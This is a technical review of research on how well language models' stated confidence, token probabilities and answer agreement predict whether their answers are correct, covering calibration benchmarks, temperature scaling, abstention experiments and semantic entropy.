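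The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which one to believe. On the logic puzzles, four models solved more than 95%. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, yet their average stated confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. GPT-4o was more confident than o3 (86% against 82%) but much less accurate (36% against 97%).

### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

In the table, models appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but the question sets also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives a probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

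Nobody needs to wait for a real person to die to score the answer. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give qᵢ, the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person now aged a, a guess g and a margin of r years:

true probability = Σᵢ (chance of living from a to i) × qᵢ, for every age i from g − r to g + r

chance of living from a to i = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

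The evaluator can therefore compare each stated probability with a true one, instead of with a single right or wrong outcome. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question, and the researchers define difficulty as the chance that this guess is wrong. Across all the questions, the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. The models' 53% is close to that maximum, so the test mostly measures how well they estimated their chances of being right.

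With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the true probability rose by 82 points.

Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If random errors make some hard questions seem easy and some easy ones seem hard, average confidence will be too high on the hard questions and too low on the easy ones. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on easy questions and 35% on hard ones, but states 80% and 50%. It is underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones, yet it has no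 general bias, since confidence and accuracy both average 65%.

Noise doesn't explain everything, because the models were also too confident overall. The researchers suggest that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing, and that training on human ratings may reward answers that sound sure. Even so, the hard-easy effect means that no single figure describes how overconfident a model is. A harder test would have produced a gap wider than nine points, and a test of only science questions would have led to the opposite conclusion.

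Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval, with an average correlation between stated and true probability of 0.94 versus 0.48. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. The slope is about 0 if confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 1.00, so that model's confidence was about the same whether its answer had to be correct to within one year or 20.

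Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized the life tables, which are public. When the researchers had another model read the responses, it found clear use of specific table values in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the 4,188 responses that showed no sign of this, though only 45 of them came from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. LifeEval also makes it unusually easy for models to match their stated confidence to their accuracy, because each question includes a margin that indicates much of its difficulty, unlike a question such as "Who directed Fight Club?"

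### Accurate models and calibrated models

*Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests whether calibration improves along with accuracy in 15 more recent models. One of its authors wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter concern physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter require precise arithmetic, and others ask for particular words from well-known books. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models answered every question three times, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100.

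Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. Both have Brier scores that round to 0.103, so this is closer to a tie than to evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge. The results of a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question are better evidence. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, about 12 points below Gemini, but had nearly the same Brier score, at 0.105.

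Five of the 15 models did worse than a calibrated guesser. With four options, someone who picks at random and always states 25% is right a quarter of the time and has an expected Brier score of:

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

A model can lose to this guesser and still be well calibrated. In the ten-answer example, a score of 0.6 for every answer was perfectly calibrated but still had a Brier score of 0.24. A Brier score between 0.1875 and 0.25 is therefore compatible with good calibration, but a higher one is not, because a calibrated model scores at most 0.25 even if it can't rank its answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about the physical situations and the words from books.

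Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence levels, and its answers were right more often when its stated confidence was higher. It was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Most of the better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. Within the GPT-5 family, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at the lowest reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest, so extra reasoning helped only up to the standard setting.

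The scoring rules affect some of these results. When a model refused to answer, the evaluators assigned it a random answer with 25% confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and Google's 2.5 generation, on questions that asked for words from a copyrighted book. These refusals reveal little about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Wording and tone

Some of what raises a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in the reasoning that nine models wrote before answering multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by adding "So, the answer is" to the end of the reasoning and reading off the probability of the option the model chose. Because they used this probability rather than a number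 the model stated, the findings apply only indirectly to stated confidence. They then fitted one statistical model to estimate which words and phrases went with higher confidence, and another to estimate which went with correct answers.

In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the words "looking" and "yes" were among the strongest predictors of high confidence but had zero weight as predictors of accuracy. "Maybe" and "perhaps" were also associated with higher confidence, so a reader who took these hedges in its reasoning as signs of doubt would have misread the model. "Double check" was associated with lower confidence.

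To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases that raised confidence most. Expected calibration error fell for seven of the nine models. They describe this as better calibration without a loss of performance, but in their own results one model's calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.08 while its accuracy dropped from 62% to 25%. Telling models to use the phrases should have made calibration worse, but it improved for five of the nine. The first part of the work shows a clear link between wording and confidence, but these experiments don't establish that the wording is the cause.

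Most people never ask a chatbot for a numerical confidence rating, so they can judge its confidence only from its tone. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to five widely used chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and fact-checkers marked the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published that October, reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

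*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test by TRT Haber, gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini calculated small-boat arrivals in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from a running total that included August 1. According to Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, the real problem was that chatbots gave current and outdated answers in the same confident tone. This is his judgment after reading a great many answers. The charity's five criteria include whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, but they don't rate how sure each answer sounds, so the test didn't measure how strongly tone and accuracy were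 related.

Polished answers may even be less reliable. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Forum found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. However, the company graded the answers with its own AI model, and longer, more detailed answers have more room for mistakes.

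### Newer models

Two small tests from the second half of 2026 included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant documents.

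With only the needed documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or higher on all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, and 83% of the answers were right. Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence scores, which made them more useful for deciding which answers to keep. In the condition with irrelevant documents, 81% of the Fable 5 answers that included a confidence score were right. Keeping only those scored 90 or higher would leave about two-thirds of them and raise accuracy to 89%. The same cutoff would leave 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and raise accuracy only from 79% to 81%.

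The size of GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence is uncertain because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such variants, 46 answers across all the models changed from wrong to right. Confident errors remained common under every scoring method he tried.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes a case where models' confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Six models had to match three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose texts that go against stereotype, so the most formal answer came from the 17-year-old. When the models saw the answers without any background, Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of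 88%. In five of the six models, more confident answers were no more accurate, and in some they were less accurate. The study shows that a misleading cue can produce errors and high confidence together, but three texts are too few to show how often this happens.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. The card, which documents the model's tests, describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after a biology exercise, because the model overestimated how new small variations on existing work were. This finding concerns the model's scientific judgment. It can't be compared with the other figures because it doesn't measure stated probabilities against outcomes.

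These results make it harder to generalize from one model to the next, though they don't overturn the findings on older models. Fable 5 was 27 points underconfident on Lee's matching task and close to calibrated in the top confidence range on Sánchez's questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated on average on the matching task, with 64% confidence and 63% accuracy, but considerably overconfident about the documents.

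### Ranking and numerical values

When a single model answers many questions of varied difficulty, the answers it states most confidently tend to be right more often, and this tendency is strong in some reasoning models. It is weak when a model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence score, and it can fail when the questions contain a misleading cue. Stated confidence is least useful for choosing between models, since the more confident model may be much less accurate.

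The numerical values are less reliable. Answers stated at 90% confidence may be right 95% of the time or 60% of the time, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Correcting the numbers on one set of questions may not help on another. On BoolQ, the 11 models were about ten points too confident on average. On SciQ, they were already 5 points too cautious, so subtracting the same ten points would widen the gap to 15. An operator who wants to read stated confidence as a probability therefore has to correct it using questions about as hard as the ones the system will face.

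## Does the probability a model gives its answer track truth better than the confidence it states?

A model that states 95% confidence in nearly every answer may still give those answers quite different token probabilities. Anyone who can see these probabilities can use them to rank the answers. On short questions that models answer without reasoning first, token probability usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The advantage depends on how researchers measure the probability, and it can disappear when a model reasons at length.

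### Reading the probability of an answer

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator labels the options with letters and asks the model to reply with only a letter. The model assigns each letter a probability of being the next token. The evaluator divides each of these probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. The answer probability is the resulting value for the option the model chose.

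An evaluator can also score the full text of each option. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, did this in two ways. For an option made up of tokens t₁ to t_L:

summed score = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)

average score = summed score ÷ L

Researchers can turn the options' scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Averaging the score over an answer's tokens corrects for length. A free-form answer has no list of options to compare it with, so researchers often use the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is e to the power of the average score.

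A claim's probability is split among its wordings, so ranking free-form answers to different questions by probability can also put them in the wrong order. If a model names Fincher in 70% of its attempts but writes exactly "David Fincher" in only 40%, that string has a probability of 40%. An answer such as a year has few alternative wordings, so its probability is hardly reduced. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by using lettered options. A model shown "(B) George Washington" can answer with the letter, so its probability isn't split between "Washington" and longer versions of the name.

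When a question comes without a list of possible answers, researchers can group a model's answers by meaning and add up the probability in each group. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that these totals are well calibrated for base models, which have only learned to predict text, as long as the models answer without reasoning first. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer.

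### Temperature scaling

Answer probabilities are often much too high. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of option i out of k options:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_k/T)]

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling temperature, but here it changes only the number the evaluator reads, not what the model writes. Suppose four options have scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the top option has a probability of 97%. At T = 4.1, the value researchers fitted for GPT-4o in an experiment described below, it has 53%. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), evaluators usually take a separate set of questions with known answers and pick the T that makes the correct answers as probable as possible overall, which is called minimizing the negative log-likelihood.

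Temperature scaling never changes which option is most probable, but with more than two options it can change how answers to different questions rank by probability. Suppose the top option's logit is 1 point above that of a single serious rival in one question, and 2.5 points above those of three equal rivals in another. At T = 1, the top options have probabilities of 73% and 80%. At T = 4, they have 56% and 38%, so the order reverses. Temperature scaling can therefore affect AUROC as well as calibration.

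### How training affects calibration

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) named temperature scaling and compared a five-layer image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one from 2016. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the new one was more accurate but overconfident. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still improve its training score by making its probabilities more extreme. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse.

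In an early study of language models with up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

Those models had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, often by rewarding the responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked poorly calibrated, although adjusting the temperature largely fixed the problem on several tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the same pattern of good calibration before post-training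 and overconfidence after it. Calibration also varied greatly between generations of models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

Not all post-training has this effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third that was also trained on people's preferences between responses. This is probably because the first two stages of training use scoring rules, like the Brier score, under which a model does best by giving its true probabilities. Preference training does not use such a rule, which fits Wagner and Abend's argument that learning to give the best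 response pushes answer probability away from the chance of being right.

Luo and colleagues measured miscalibration across 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, expected calibration error averaged 23.7%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 9.8%. They also propose a way to set T without using the correct answers. Their method adjusts T until the post-trained model's probabilities resemble those of its pretrained version, using only the questions on which both versions choose the same option. When they choose different options, the pretrained model's probability refers to a different answer, and including those questions makes T too high. The method reduced the error to 8.6%.

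### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. The evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies:

P(True) = p("True") ÷ [p("True") + p("False")]

P(True) avoids the problem of split wordings because the reply is a single word however the answer is phrased. Although it comes from token probabilities, it measures the model's assessment of its own answer, so it is closer to stated confidence than to support. Kadavath and colleagues found that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, and often worked much better when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the question.

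Phalod tested whether the extra request helps when answer probability is already available. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen 7B to 0.886, from 0.555 with the average score described above. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the gain was only from 0.593 to 0.667, and for the small model TinyLlama AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363. A model that gives a misconception as its answer may well also rate it true when asked to check. The summed score often did better than P(True) on TruthfulQA, but Phalod evaluated the summed score on the answers selected by that score, so this comparison reflects differences in the answers as well as in how well they were ranked.

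The probabilities behind a model's stated confidence can contain more information than the statement. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four models trained to interpret the internal activity of other models. When asked to choose a confidence label, these models nearly always favored "very high". Even so, the probabilities they gave to all five labels ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the confidence numbers they wrote.

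### Why comparisons disagree

Earlier comparisons of answer probability and stated confidence reached different conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that found stated confidence better calibrated, and a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that favored answer probability for less common questions. Kim and Kang show that which measure does better can depend on the text that comes before the answer when researchers measure its probability.

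Kim and Kang asked five open models questions from four datasets, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then measured each answer's token probability after different prompts, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked correct the same. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Answer probability had an average of 0.568 after the question alone and 0.757 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed which measure scored higher, by more than sampling error could explain.

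The instruction in the prompt accounted for most of this shift. When the prompt asked only for a short guess, answer probability tracked truth better than stated confidence by just 0.02. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability whether or not it is true. The average answer probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, so a cutoff chosen under one prompt would be useless under the other.

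Kim and Kang recommend the original prompt for operators deciding which of a model's own answers to release. With that prompt, answer probability was on average a better guide than stated confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also reports that token probability was a better guide than the confidence conveyed by a model's wording. This held on every dataset when results were averaged over five models.

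Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. When Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to trivia questions, the models' stated confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a name than for an accepted alternative. The gap between a correct answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question was only 6 points.

### Kumaran's commit-or-abstain experiment

Kumaran compared how well the probability a model gives its answer and the confidence it states predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would later stand by it. In the first phase, four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Some questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions to which Kumaran added answer options. The others came from the science and technology part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model then saw its answer again and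 rated the chance that it was correct, once by choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and once by giving a number from 0 to 100.

In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and had to choose whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or abstain. The first phase didn't mention this choice, so it couldn't have influenced the ratings.

Kumaran applied temperature scaling to the answer probabilities, fitting the temperature T on separate questions. The fitted values ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, which suggests the raw probabilities were severely overconfident. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

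| Questions | Model | Stated label | Stated number | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
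| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Answer probability tracked correctness best in every row, scoring 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68, excluding Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which stated 100 in more than 98% of cases. Gemma 4 also gave a usable number for only 296 of the 500 questions in that row, so its three figures are based on partly different sets of answers. Expected calibration error was at most 0.07 for answer probability and as high as 0.50 for stated confidence, but this comparison is unfair because Kumaran corrected only the answer probabilities.

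### Truth or readiness to commit?

Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would commit to an answer or abstain than whether the answer was true. On SimpleQA, Qwen's stated number had an AUROC of 0.88 for the decision and 0.63 for truth, while its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.67 for the decision and 0.73 for truth. Across the eight rows, the stated labels predicted the decision better than truth by a median of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for answer probability. Because of this gap, Kumaran views stated confidence as a readiness to stand by an answer.

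The same gap could have a simpler explanation. Stated confidence might be a noisy estimate of whether an answer is correct, and the model might commit to the answer whenever that estimate is above a cutoff such as 60%. Stated confidence would then predict perfectly whether the model commits, because it determines that decision, but the noise would limit how well it predicts whether the answer is correct.

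To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability predicts. A straight line fitted to the data gives the prediction, and the residual is how far each actual rating lies above or below that line. If the line predicts a rating of 80% for an answer with a probability of 60%, an actual rating of 90% has a residual of +10 points. For the stated labels, the residual predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for truth was 0.49, about the same as guessing. Answer probability passes the reverse test, which is a form of the matched-confidence test. After Kumaran removed the part of it that stated confidence predicts, the residual still had a median AUROC of 0.69 for truth.

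A separate analysis indicates that stated confidence adds little information about whether an answer is correct once the answer's probability is known. In regressions that combined all three scores, answer probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the scores explained about correctness. Stated confidence ratings accounted for a median of about 2%.

The residual is weaker evidence for a separate readiness to commit. Kumaran argues that under the simpler explanation, the residual would be pure measurement noise and would predict neither truth nor the decision. But this holds only if the noise doesn't affect the decision. Suppose two answers have equally good evidence, and noise raises the first one's rating to 70% and lowers the second's to 50%. If the cutoff is 60%, the model commits to the first and abstains on the second. The residual then predicts the decision even though the model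 has no separate readiness to commit.

Kumaran also points to cases in which the residual is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which additional evidence of truth couldn't explain. The subtraction itself can cause this when a model gives almost every answer the same rating, because the residual then mostly ranks answers in the reverse order of their probability. With Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for truth, so reversing it would give 0.20, close to the residual's 0.22. Kumaran treats those ratings as degenerate, but a milder version of the effect can occur wherever many ratings are identical.

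Evidence from inside the network makes a separate component more plausible. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's internal activity just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining, and trained simple classifiers on it. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran then isolated a pattern of activity linked to stated confidence but not to answer probability. Adding this pattern to the network's activity while the model was deciding whether to abstain changed how often it did. The decision therefore seems to draw on something that answer probability doesn't capture, though this could still be the model's faulty estimate of its accuracy.

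### Does confidence cause models to abstain?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) manipulated Gemma 3's confidence directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and its average on 25 where the preference was weak. They added or subtracted this difference while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the answer options and the option to abstain, and another quarter came from a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

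Abstaining more often improved accuracy only modestly. When the intervention cut the share of questions Gemma 3 answered from 93% to 33.5%, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions without any intervention, and its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence and answer probability each helped predict abstention in all four models they tested, after accounting for the other. Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so a model that decides for itself when to abstain may be relying partly on the less accurate signal. An operator might get better results by setting a cutoff on answer probability, but Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare the two policies with the same share of questions answered.

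### Hidden probabilities and long reasoning

Many commercial models hide their token probabilities. Even in Kumaran's own study, suitable probabilities were unavailable for two of the four reasoning models.

When a model reasons at length, the probability of its final answer may reveal little about its accuracy. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer gets a probability near 100% whether it is right or wrong. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asking for the model's current answer. On a set of hard graduate-level questions, the model had not yet settled on an answer at that point, and AUROC was about 0.52. Measuring the probability after the full reasoning raised AUROC only to 0.58.

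Kumaran could compare answer probability with stated confidence in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence tracked truth better in four. On MMLU-Pro, switching reasoning on lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3's answer probability from 0.71 to 0.54, while that of its stated confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Measures that cover the whole chain of reasoning may do better than the probability of a single token, but researchers haven't agreed on one.

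## Are answers that a model keeps repeating more accurate?

In most tests, the answers a model repeats are right more often than the ones it doesn't. The difference is larger when the model's wrong answers vary than when it keeps making the same mistake. In a small direct comparison on trivia questions, agreement among a model's answers predicted accuracy less well than its stated confidence did.

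### Voting over repeated attempts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a method that samples several chains of reasoning from one model and returns the most common final answer. In one example, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between them. When the decoder always took the most probable token, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

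The method relies on correct chains converging on one answer while an unsure model's mistakes scatter. The vote can fail if the mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over 25 attempts is right more than 90% of the time. If the 60% all give the same wrong answer, the vote is right only about 15% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

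On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, choosing the most common answer among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the share of samples that backed the winning answer. They suggested using the samples not only to choose an answer but also to judge how reliable it is, with low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

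### Semantic entropy

Votes are harder to count when free-form answers word the same claim differently. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. The program first samples several answers, ten in most of their experiments. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. Finally, it adds up the probability p of each group c and calculates:

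semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

If token probabilities are hidden, the share of samples in each group can replace p. Ten answers that all name Fincher have an entropy of 0, even if their wording differs. Five answers naming Fincher, three naming Coppola and two naming Tarantino have an entropy of 1.03.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.698 for the model's own P(True) rating and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy sometimes groups answers incorrectly. In one case it separated answers that gave only the year 1998 from answers that gave the full date, which overstated the model's uncertainty.

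Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, might name one variant of a protein on some attempts and a different variant on others. The researchers state that the measure doesn't help with errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats. In the earlier voting example, entropy is 1.75 when the 60% of wrong attempts scatter over six answers, but only 0.67 when they all give the same answer. The second question therefore gets the safer score, even though it is the one on which voting usually fails.

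### A direct comparison with stated confidence

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested agreement and stated confidence on the same answers. They gave two models 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and asked for a confidence score with each answer. They then asked each question three more times and measured how many of the new answers matched the original. In a further request, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be true. After they dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, the AUROC values were:

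| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more attempts | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of the first and third scores | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement did worst because the models repeated some of their errors. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight matched all three further attempts. A right answer can at best tie with one of these errors, and a tie counts as half a win. Even if every right answer had also been unanimous, DeepSeek's AUROC for agreement couldn't have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½) ÷ 9, or 0.78, so the four repeated errors account for nearly all of its shortfall. More attempts might have broken some of these ties, so this only tests agreement across a few attempts.

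Averaging agreement with stated confidence helped for DeepSeek and hurt for Sonnet, but neither change was larger than chance could explain.

Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. They kept the answers fixed and reworded the later request for confidence, asking in one version for the chance that the answer was right and in the other for the chance that it was wrong. Rewording changed the scores by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cutoff of 0.8. For Sonnet, AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one wording and 0.909 with the other, both still well above the AUROC for agreement.

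Grading errors also affected the results. An automatic comparison with the reference answers gave accuracies of 0.86 and 0.88. Meyer and colleagues then checked by hand every answer marked wrong, and accuracy rose to 0.909 and 0.919. In one case, the reference credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model correctly said eight. If a model is confident in a right answer that is marked wrong, it appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues did not check the answers marked right, so any wrong answers among them still count as correct.

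Each model made only eight or nine errors, so each error determines 11% to 13% of an AUROC value. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement by 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.15 for Sonnet, which is less than the weight of two errors. The study casts doubt on the idea that agreement is generally the better guide, but it has too few errors to establish how much worse agreement is.

### Agreement on hard questions

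In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured agreement on a much larger scale. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, or 265,000 samples in total. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Others came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

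Agreement was positively correlated with the correctness of the majority answer in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They were higher on AIME than on GPQA in every pair with the same model and prompt, probably because wrong answers can be spread across about a thousand values on AIME but only three on GPQA.

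The largest model, GPT-4.1, repeated itself most on GPQA. Its agreement reached 80% in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all its results. Keeping only the high-agreement answers therefore hardly reduced the error rate. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, agreement reached 80% in 62% of the results on the same questions, and the same cutoff lowered the error rate from 48% to 36%.

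The participants didn't record which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than mini (89% against 82%), and both were right 48% of the time. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.41, too close to separate in such a small test. The rerun supports the finding that GPT-4.1 repeated itself more without being right more often, but it doesn't settle whether agreement was a worse guide for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

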